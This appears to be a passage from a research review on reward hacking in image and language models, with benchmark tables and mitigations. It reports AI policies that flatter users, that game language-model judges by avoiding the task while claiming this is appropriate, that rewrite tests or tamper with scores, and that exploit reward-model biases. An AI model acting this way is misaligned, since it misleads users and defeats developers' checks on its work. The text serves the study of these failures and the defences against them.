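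So image generators, like language models, can hack a reward without its gradient, but these results don't show whether using the gradient makes hacking worse. To test that, researchers would have to train the same generator with and without the gradient until both versions reach the same proxy reward, then ask people to compare the images. Neither study provides this comparison, because Hong and colleagues used only reward scores and Kim and Sim used only the gradient.

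Yan and colleagues compared methods at nearly the same proxy reward, but none of them differentiates through the reward model. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods until its Aesthetic Score had risen from 5.5 to about 6.0, then measured other qualities.

| | Aesthetic Score (training reward) | ImageReward | PickScore | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.51 | 0.92 | 21.29 | 0.646 |
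| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.68 | 21.31 | 0.517 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.79 | 21.12 | 0.643 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.90 | 20.99 | 0.601 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 5.97 | 1.00 | 21.56 | 0.653 |

ImageReward and PickScore are both learned models of human preference. At almost the same proxy reward, ImageReward fell well below its starting value with TDPO and rose above it with Yan and colleagues' method. So the details of a training method can matter a great deal, even among methods that use only scores. To isolate the effect of the gradient, a test would need to compare several pathwise methods with several score-based methods, rather than one of each.

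### Sharp and flat rewards

Kim and Sim tested a more specific version of the adversarial argument. They propose that a reward model is least reliable where its score changes sharply with small changes to the image. They define the sharpness of a reward as the average, over a set of images x, of

r(x) − (the lowest score within a distance ρ of x).

Searching the whole neighbourhood would be slow, so the method takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For a small ρ, the sharpness is then roughly ρ times the length of the reward model's gradient.

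Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 using DRaFT, with a version of HPS as the reward, and measured the reward's sharpness throughout training. They couldn't measure the true reward, so they used PickScore and ImageReward instead. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, so both scores tended to be lower when the reward was sharper.

This fits the hypothesis, but the measurements come from successive stages of training. Any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated, even if neither causes the other. The study also has no matching run that used only scores, so it can't show whether following the gradient leads to sharper regions than training on scores alone.

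The remedy is to optimise a "flattened" reward, which is the lowest score an image could get after a tiny change. Suppose image A scores 5.0 but a tiny change would cut this to 2.0, while image B scores 4.0 and no tiny change would take it below 3.5. B has the higher flattened reward, even though A has the higher original score.

The method doesn't change the reward model or its training. In each update, the program first finds two small changes that each lower the score, one to the image and one to the generator's weights. Bochem and colleagues applied the second technique, changing the weights, to the simulated ant. The program then calculates the gradient with both changes in place and applies it to the original weights. This takes at least two gradient calculations per update.

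The table gives average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPS benchmark's test prompts, in order of the training reward.

| Training method | HPS (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| DRaFT, last step only | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.13 |
| DRaFT, flattened | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.19 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |
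| DRTune | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.84 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.79 |
| DRTune, flattened | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.90 |
| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.93 |

Flattening raised all three scores for every method. But it also raised the training reward, so the models with and without flattening were not compared at equal reward, and the gain may partly reflect more effective optimisation. The clearest example is AlignProp, which had barely improved on the starting model before flattening, even on the reward it was optimising.

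The table also shows little sign of severe hacking. The judges' scores mostly rise with the training reward, and ordinary ReFL and DRTune have higher scores than the flattened versions of DRaFT and AlignProp. The one clear exception is ordinary AlignProp, which lowered PickScore below its starting value. Either these runs stopped before they overoptimised much, or the judges share the training reward's errors.

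Shared errors are plausible because the judges are also learned models. According to Hong and colleagues, HPS and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. ImageReward uses a different network but scored the image with artefacts higher in 62 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, and the results favoured flattening, but they treat this only as supporting evidence because the group was too small for firm conclusions.

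Kim and Sim report that changing the image and changing the weights each help, and their figures mostly support this. With DRTune, however, either change alone lowered PickScore slightly, from 21.91 to 21.83, while making both changes avoided the drop.

The effects were small on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model. ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37 while raising the training reward from 30.48 to 31.22. With flattening, PickScore was 22.41 and the training reward was 31.43. The method therefore seems useful, but there is only indirect evidence that it works by preventing adversarial exploitation.

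### Using other reward models as a check

A generator trained on one reward model may produce images that other reward models score poorly. GARDO, a method from He et al., uses this disagreement to decide which images need a KL penalty. It ranks each image within its batch by the proxy reward and by two other models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. If an image beats 90% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 40% on the other two, its uncertainty is 0.9 minus the average of 0.2 and 0.4, or 0.6. GARDO penalises only the roughly 10% of images with the highest uncertainty.

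GARDO also regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty doesn't increasingly hold back training. It encourages variety by multiplying the advantage of each above-average image by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group.

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. They did not use HPSv3, a later version of HPS, in the training.

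| Training method | GenEval (training reward) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

At the same proxy reward, GARDO avoided most, but not all, of the loss in HPSv3. This is good evidence that hacking is not an inevitable result of a high proxy reward. But the evidence comes from learned judges, and He and colleagues' results on Aesthetic Score and ImageReward carry less weight because GARDO uses both.

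He and colleagues' run with a KL penalty on every image had the best HPSv3 but a GenEval score of only 0.81. Liang and colleagues found that a penalty mainly slows training. When their runs with and without it reached similar rewards, the images showed similar kinds of hacking, though this was judged by eye rather than measured. If that judgement is right, the high HPSv3 in He and colleagues' run may mostly reflect its lower proxy reward.

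He and colleagues also tested a much simpler change to GRPO. They stopped dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step that magnifies tiny differences in score. Without it, the HPSv3 score was slightly higher, at 6.91, and the GenEval score slightly lower, at 0.94.

A developer can also train on several rewards at once. Liang and colleagues found that adding HPS to GenEval brought back the missing backgrounds. The combination delayed hacking and made it milder, but the shortcuts could still take over in long runs, so the researchers recommend stopping early. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with a detector made training steadier but still left oversaturated colours and distorted objects.

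Adding rewards also slows progress on each of them. In 300 iterations on GenEval alone, Liang and colleagues' method reached a GenEval score of 0.976 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When they trained equally on GenEval, HPS and a measure of how well images match their prompts, it reached 0.924. For GRPO, the score fell from 0.962 to 0.771. He and colleagues found that a model took much longer to learn to render text when they gave Aesthetic Score and ImageReward a weight of 10% each.

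Adding more rewards helps little if they all miss the same errors. Hong and colleagues therefore built a reward to detect the errors the others had missed. They asked an open vision-language model whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, and used about 200 example images to refine the wording of the question. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "no". It was higher for the clean image in 80% of the 202 pairs.

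Adding this reward to HPS raised the realism score of the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.47 to 0.66, above its starting value of 0.55. Its aesthetics score fell from 0.65 to 0.58, partly because the colours were less exaggerated. The artefact detector is also a learned model, with a 20% error rate, so a generator could exploit it too.

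## What does reward hacking look like in language models trained on learned rewards?

Language models trained on learned rewards tend to drift towards long answers, lists, agreement with the user and a confident tone. Good answers often have these features, so a reward model can learn to give high scores to the features themselves. Wang and colleagues consider this the most common form of reward hacking.

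### Length and formatting

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly such habits affect scores. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) became more pronounced and the rest stayed roughly the same. For each feature, they compared the verdicts of four reward models and three language-model judges with people's verdicts on 100 pairs of answers.

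The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the five features. The models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. On jargon and vagueness, their choices conflicted with the human majority more than half the time.

All four reward models learned from the same set of comparisons, and the researchers examined 2,500 of those comparisons. Annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it.

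Even a mild preference can have a large effect on the policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% preference for lists corresponds to an advantage of 0.64 points. If two answers are otherwise equally good, a reward model that has learned this advantage always scores the list higher, although about a third of people would choose the other answer. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, optimising the standard objective then multiplies the odds of a list by about 600. A policy that used lists in 10% of its answers would then use them in more than 98%.

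In the rewritten pairs, people favoured lists about as often as the reward models did. Jargon is a clearer case of the reward models exaggerating a preference, because they favoured it much more than people did. Across all five features, the amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had one of these features added. Average disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers attribute this rise to overcorrection, since the reward models had favoured flattery less often than people did even before this training.

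### Flattery

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user who needs correcting. A common explanation is that this comes from the comparison data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn to reward agreement if labellers favour replies that accept the user's premise, and how optimisation then amplifies it. The paper also derives which form of labeller bias makes a learned reward favour agreement over correctness.

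Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked for such a bias in three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). A language model graded how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last column covers only invalid claims about moral or personal matters. It gives the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

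| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Difference on invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and often largest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But optimisation can turn a weak preference into a strong tendency, as the arithmetic for lists shows. Excluding ties, people in HH-RLHF chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time. The study did not train models on these datasets, so it can't show how much flattery that preference would produce.

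### Confident tone and RewardHackBench

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, tested reward models on a wider range of flaws, including overconfidence. Their benchmark, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 pairs of replies. Each pair has a sound reply and a "hacked" reply with one of 13 kinds of flaw. For the 784 pairs about law, policy or compliance, a language model rewrote a sound reply to include the flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the result. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of instruction following.

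The researchers tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs. The table shows how often the models failed to score the sound reply higher, for seven of the 13 flaws.

| Flaw in the hacked reply | Average failure rate | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out hedges such as "likely" or "generally" | 40% | 23% | 79% |
| Omits part of a legal test | 38% | 21% | 54% |
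| Answers a similar but different question | 33% | 10% | 55% |
| Adds real citations that do not support the point | 29% | 4% | 54% |
| Cites invented sources | 23% | 2% | 66% |
| Bends the reasoning towards the user's wishes | 16% | 1% | 49% |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 3% | 0% | 13% |

Missing hedges caused the most failures, and flattery caused far fewer. Most rows have only 60 to 70 pairs per model, so small differences mean little. Across all pairs, failure rates ranged from 16% to 32%. The 20-billion-parameter model failed more often than a 3-billion-parameter model from another family.

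The benchmark does not show where the preference for certainty came from, but labellers' own preference for confident answers may have taught it.

The same paper proposes a way to repair a reward model without retraining it. The last layer computes the score as w · h, where h is a list of numbers that represents the reply and w is a list of weights. For each of the three or four flaws on which a model did worst, the researchers took training pairs in which the hacked reply had won and averaged the change in h from the sound reply to the hacked one. This gives one direction v for each flaw. The edit is

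new w = w − α · (the part of w that lies along these directions).

Suppose there is a single direction v, of length 1, and w · v = 0.5. A hacked reply that lies 3 units further along v gains 1.5 points. With α = 1 it gains nothing, and with α = 1.25 it loses 0.375 points. The researchers chose values of α between 1.1 and 2.5, so every edited model penalises movement along these directions.

On the targeted flaws, the edit raised the average share of pairs in which the sound reply scored higher from about 62% to 86%. Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with ordinary comparisons raised it to about 70%. On the other flaws, the edit improved five models and made three slightly worse. Seven of the eight models scored higher on a separate, general benchmark.

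Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a policy against an edited reward model. The edit removes only the errors they had found, and a policy trained against the edited model could still find others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

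The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to encourage flattery.

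The updated GPT‑4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and launched the update.

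OpenAI's user trial was a weak check because it partly measured what training had rewarded. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If people rate flattery highly, a model trained on ratings will do well in them.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

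OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company published no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. It also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect in a test of 14 models. When a short profile matching the user preceded the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. Some flattery therefore depends on the information the model has about the user when it answers, as well as on its training.

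### Goblins

In a second, mostly harmless case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increasing use of the word "goblin" to a specific reward. The word appeared in ChatGPT's replies 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used it still more, usually in metaphors.

The "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could choose produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained this personality with its own reward signal, meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same tasks without those words. OpenAI says it didn't know it was rewarding mentions of these creatures, but doesn't describe how it built the signal.

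The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI had reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised training, which reinforced the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to suppress the habit.

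### Language models as judges

Instead of training a reward model on comparisons, a developer can ask a general language model to judge each reply, for example by giving it a mark from 0 to 9. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, averaged the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If a judge gives a 50% probability to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 6, the reward is 7.1.

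A rubric grader answers yes-or-no questions written for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, which adds the absolute weights of the good features present and the bad features absent, then divides by the total absolute weight. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 5 to stating the right dose, 3 to warning about a drug interaction and −2 to making an unsupported diagnosis. A reply that states the right dose, omits the warning and makes no diagnosis scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. GRPO then uses this score like any other reward.

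A language-model judge follows written instructions that a developer can read and edit, whereas changing a fitted reward model's standard usually means retraining it. But a judge also has biases from its own training. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, language-model judges preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. Because a judge interprets the reply as language, its judgement could also be influenced by a reply that argues for its own quality.

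The instructions can also encourage flattery by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views", although the request had not mentioned agreement. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on rubrics that promoted 20 such values, and on opposite rubrics that played each value down. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained on the promoting rubrics and 36.9% when trained on the opposite ones. The gap grew throughout training and was in the same direction for all 20 values, but it was small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

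### How often judges are wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues compared rubric graders with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-5 wrongly judged that a reply met a criterion in about 4% of its verdicts. GPT-4o-mini did so in 10% of verdicts on medical questions and 20% on science questions, and a smaller open model did so in 37% and 31%, respectively.

When GPT-4o-mini graded a policy during training, errors became more common among the criteria that had gained credit since the previous checkpoint. The share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

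In about a third of the errors, the grader accepted a reply that met only some parts of a criterion. In another third, it gave credit for something the reply had only implied or left out. The rest were loose matches, such as a reply on the right topic that did not make the required claim. The strong grader made about a seventh as many errors, of the same kinds and in similar proportions.

Even an accurate grader can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers by a majority of 85.8%, while judges without it preferred the original model's answers by a majority of 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of some statement, and the trained model wrote longer answers that made more claims but were less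 factually correct and less relevant. This is a recent case of a bias towards length, though it came from the rubric rather than from human comparisons.

A judge that reasons before scoring may be harder to exploit, but Liu, Yu and colleagues found that it can still fail. They trained smaller judges to imitate a 120-billion-parameter gold judge. On test data, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold judge about equally well. Policies trained on judges without reasoning soon overoptimised, while those trained on reasoning judges got very high scores from the gold judge.

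But the policies had earned their high scores by learning to avoid the task and include text that made this look appropriate. The gold judge accepted such replies, although its instructions already prohibited manipulation. GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, accepted them too, and an 8-billion-parameter policy beat the reference model in about 90% of the benchmark's creative-writing comparisons. Gold scores and benchmark results would both have suggested an excellent model, and the researchers found the trick by reading the replies. Ackermann and colleagues also saw a policy hack its judge.

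### Programmed checks

Many of the reward-hacking incidents reported in 2026 involve no learned reward. In mathematics and coding, the reward often comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. A policy can exploit this program, for example by rewriting the tests or tampering with the score.

Rogero notes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that user ratings and unit tests are both proxies. They fail in different ways. A test program has no fitting error, and its faults come from what its developers left unchecked or unprotected. Developers can often fix the program once they understand an exploit. A learned reward's preference for confident answers is spread over its weights, so there is no single line of code to correct.

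*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts the explicit rule-gaming seen under programmed checks with the flattery, self-praise and wordiness seen under rubric graders. An agent that rewrites its tests is gaming a programmed check, so its behaviour is not evidence that reward models are unreliable, and a better reward model would not have prevented it.

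A rubric-based reward can fail like a test program, because the written specification omits a criterion, or like a learned reward model, because the learned judge gives a wrong verdict on a criterion the rubric includes.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI has given the most detailed accounts of learned rewards going wrong in a released product. It names the kinds of signal it uses and, in the goblin case, the one responsible, but does not give the signals' weights or the accuracy of any reward model. In both cases, users noticed the behaviour before OpenAI investigated it. After the GPT-4o update, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and list known limitations in its update announcements.

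Researchers at Meta and Scale AI, who carried out several of the studies above, ran controlled experiments on open models. These experiments show what can happen, but not how often it happens in products. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn against treating their training results as an estimate for deployed systems.

OpenAI has also described a test of whether a model writes for its grader rather than for the user. Researchers lead the model to believe that the grader prefers something, such as a certain coding style, that conflicts with what the user or OpenAI's leadership wants, so the model can satisfy only one of them. Without this conflict, a model that adopted the style might be trying to please the grader, or it might have concluded that users like the style.

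## What keeps optimisation where the reward model is right?

Every reward model has errors, so developers try to keep the policy away from outputs where those errors are large. They can do this by restraining the policy during training or by changing the reward.

### Penalties, early stopping and resets

The standard KL penalty needs little extra computation, because the reference model only has to compute the probability of each sampled reply. But it penalises every large change from the reference model, including improvements.

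One method is to stop training early, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect in their experiments. But it is hard to know when to stop. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that human evaluation is costly and that small declines can easily go undetected.

A third option, which GARDO also uses, is to reset the reference to the current policy every so many training steps. The KL penalty then measures distance from the new reference. In the earlier example of two equally likely outputs whose scores differ by 1 point, the best policy with β = 1 produced the higher-scoring output 73% of the time. After one reset, the same calculation starts from 73% instead of 50% and gives 88%. After a second reset, it gives 95%. In general, i rounds with a coefficient of β lead to the same best policy as one round with β/i.

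Ackermann and colleagues found that resets achieve more than a weaker penalty would, contrary to the reasoning above. They trained four small language models to summarise Reddit posts, using an open reward model with 8 billion parameters as the gold reward model. With a fixed reference, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries 62% of the time. With resets it won 78% of the time, and no fixed penalty coefficient matched that. Two other models gained 8 and 16 percentage points, while the fourth, which already won 82.5% of the time, lost half a point. The main drawback is that resets need many more training steps.

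Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to what happens late in each round. The policy's gradient grew sharply after a reset and shrank only once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model's loss on the policy's current summaries also fell. So continuing to train after the reward had levelled off seems to have moved the policy to outputs that the reward model scored more accurately.

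### Penalising a large gradient

Ackermann and colleagues then built this idea into the objective. Ideally, they would subtract the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the current policy's outputs, but measuring that loss takes fresh comparisons. They subtract the squared length of the policy's gradient instead:

average proxy reward − γ · ‖gradient‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty.

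Their justification starts with the claim that this penalty favours flat peaks, where small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the reward. The gradient is zero at the exact top of any peak, but noisy training steps keep the weights slightly away from it. If the reward falls by ½ · c · d² at a distance d from the top, the slope there is c · d. At a distance of 0.1, the squared slope is 100 for a sharp peak with c = 100 and 0.01 for a flat one with c = 1.

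Flatness in the weights then limits how steep the reward can be in the outputs. If slightly different weights produce slightly different outputs with almost the same score, the score can't change abruptly around those outputs. The proof assumes a smooth reward model and outputs that vary continuously with normally distributed noise.

The last step assumes that the true reward differs little between nearly identical outputs. A large gap between their proxy rewards must then be an error. Let P be the probability that two sampled outputs are nearly identical but have proxy rewards more than K apart, and let M be the largest possible gap in their true rewards. Then the reward model's loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

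2 · (σ(K) − σ(M))² · P.

If M is 0.2, K is 2 and P is 10%, the excess loss is at least 0.02. Making such pairs rarer removes this source of error.

Computing the gradient of the penalty directly would require second derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues avoid them with a finite difference. They compute the policy's gradient, move the weights by a small number ε times that gradient, and compute the gradient again from the same sampled replies. The change in the gradient, divided by ε, gives the correction they need. In their experiments on competition mathematics, generating the replies took 7.4 seconds per step. The second gradient lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, so the whole step took about 1% longer.

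The table compares the methods on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The AlpacaFarm figures are win rates against reference answers, and the GSM8K figures are the share of test problems answered correctly.

| Task, training reward and model size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
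| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
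| GSM8K, language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row. The KL penalty helped a great deal when a language model judged the answers, but it lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points when a program checked them. This fits the view that a KL penalty is worth using mainly when the reward is unreliable.

The judge had only 1.5 billion parameters. It was given the correct answer to each problem, but the unrestrained policy still got high marks by adding excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The policy's gradient grew as this hacking began, which suggests that developers could watch for hacking without labels by monitoring the gradient's size.

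On the harder MATH benchmark, with a rule-based reward, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. On the hardest group of questions, accuracy without the penalty peaked at 15.2% after 250 steps and then fell to 14.3%, while accuracy with it reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues describe the decline as a form of reward hacking, but the reward only checks the answer, so "uneven learning" may be a better description.

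These are good results for a method that takes so little compute, but the largest policy had 3 billion parameters. On AlpacaFarm, the same GPT-4.1 Nano model supplied the preferences and judged the results, so if it rates some bad answers highly, learning to produce them would count as an improvement. The method's advantage was largest with weaker reward models, and resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

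The theory shows that a sharp peak implies an error but, as Ackermann and colleagues concede, not that a flat region is free of errors. They warn that the penalty could even cause reward hacking if the reward model is wrong in some flat regions, though they did not see this happen.

A reward model can be badly wrong even where its score changes gradually, as in the earlier example of reply length. The fitted line greatly overrates long replies, but adding ten words changes the score by only 0.15, so no two similar replies have suspiciously different scores. Kim and Sim's method of flattening image rewards guards against sharp changes in score, so it would miss the same error.

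### Ensembles

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores instead of restraining the policy. The models might be trained with different random seeds or on different parts of the data. Suppose three models score reply A at 5, 3 and 1, and reply B at 2.9, 2.8 and 2.7. The average favours A, by 3.0 to 2.8. Subtracting the standard deviation of the three scores gives A 1.4 and B 2.7, and using the lowest score also favours B. Both of these cautious methods therefore choose the reply whose scores vary less.

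According to Bukharin and colleagues, 2023 experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. One reason is that an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If scores rise with length in every sample of short replies, lines fitted to those samples will all predict even higher scores for long replies. Averaging the scores of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested would not remove the models' shared bias towards lists.

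Disagreement between reward models is also a poor measure of quality for ordinary replies. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in their random seed, and compared their disagreement with the score of a gold reward model. The correlation was −0.05 on replies from the starting policy and −0.70 on replies written to provoke disagreement. Strong disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a bad reply, but penalising all disagreement during training would mostly add noise. An ensemble of n reward models also takes n times as much compute to train and to score each reply.

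### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for outputs that a reward model overrates and trains it to score them lower. Bukharin and colleagues automated the search in a method called Adv-RM. They use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy, whose reward for a reply is

target model's score − λ · second model's score,

as long as the target model scores the reply above the starting policy's average for that prompt. The weight λ is usually above 1. With λ = 2, a reply that the target scores at 1.5 and the second model at −2 earns 5.5. A reply that they score at 1.5 and 1.2 earns −0.9. The attacking policy therefore learns to write replies that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

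The method keeps only replies with unusually large disagreement. It pairs each one with an ordinary reply from the starting policy and labels the ordinary reply as preferred. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then attack the new model in the same way. After two rounds, their attack no longer works.

The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models with up to 340 billion parameters. Some of the replies it found had no punctuation or contained random text in the middle. In a test with a gold reward model, it succeeded on every test prompt, even when success required a gold score almost two standard deviations below average. An ordinary policy trained for three times the best number of steps met that criterion on only 1.3% of test prompts.

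With the repaired reward models, RLHF could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. The repair needs no new human labels, but each round requires another reinforcement-learning run and another reward model. The method also depends on the second model to recognise bad replies. If both models overrate a reply equally, the attacking policy gets little reward for it, so the search misses the errors that the two models share.

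A reward model that resists one kind of attack may still fail against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this directly. For each reply in a training batch, their method makes an altered copy by misspelling words, swapping tokens along the reward model's gradient or inserting an unrelated sentence. It then adds a penalty of

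max(0, score of altered copy − score of original)².

If the original scores 2.0, an altered copy that scores 2.6 incurs a penalty of 0.36, while one that scores 1.5 incurs none. The method can also shift the token embeddings directly in whichever direction increases the training loss.

Tamber and colleagues found that training against one attack often gave little protection against others. Combining several kinds of training gave stronger protection, sometimes outperforming a single method on the attack it was designed for. They also report that the combination reduced reward hacking in RLHF. Their tests allowed up to 131,072 altered versions of a reply, because smaller searches made the models look more robust than they were. Reward models that have survived only a short RLHF run may also be less robust than they look.

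*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a "Hacker" policy to exploit it and an "Auditor" to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During RLHF, the Auditor reduces the reward for replies that look exploitative. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although nothing rewarded it for that, and an Auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. This makes the approach more promising than checking for a list of known exploits, but the Auditor is another learned model that a policy could exploit.

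### New labels

Fresh human labels on the current policy's outputs add information about what people want, which none of these methods does. In the reply-length example, a developer could ask people to compare replies of 400 and 800 words. Their true rewards are 4 and 0, so people would prefer the shorter one 98% of the time, and a retrained reward model could learn that longer is not always better.

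Christiano and colleagues collected labels this way in the experiments described earlier, as did Ziegler and colleagues. The best recent evidence that this matters is indirect. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a reward model trained on the policy's outputs ranked the policy's outputs more accurately than one trained only on other models' outputs. That experiment used labels from a gold model and a fixed set of outputs, so it doesn't show how much repeated rounds of human labelling would help. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a large benefit from repeated rounds, but they did not test that prediction.

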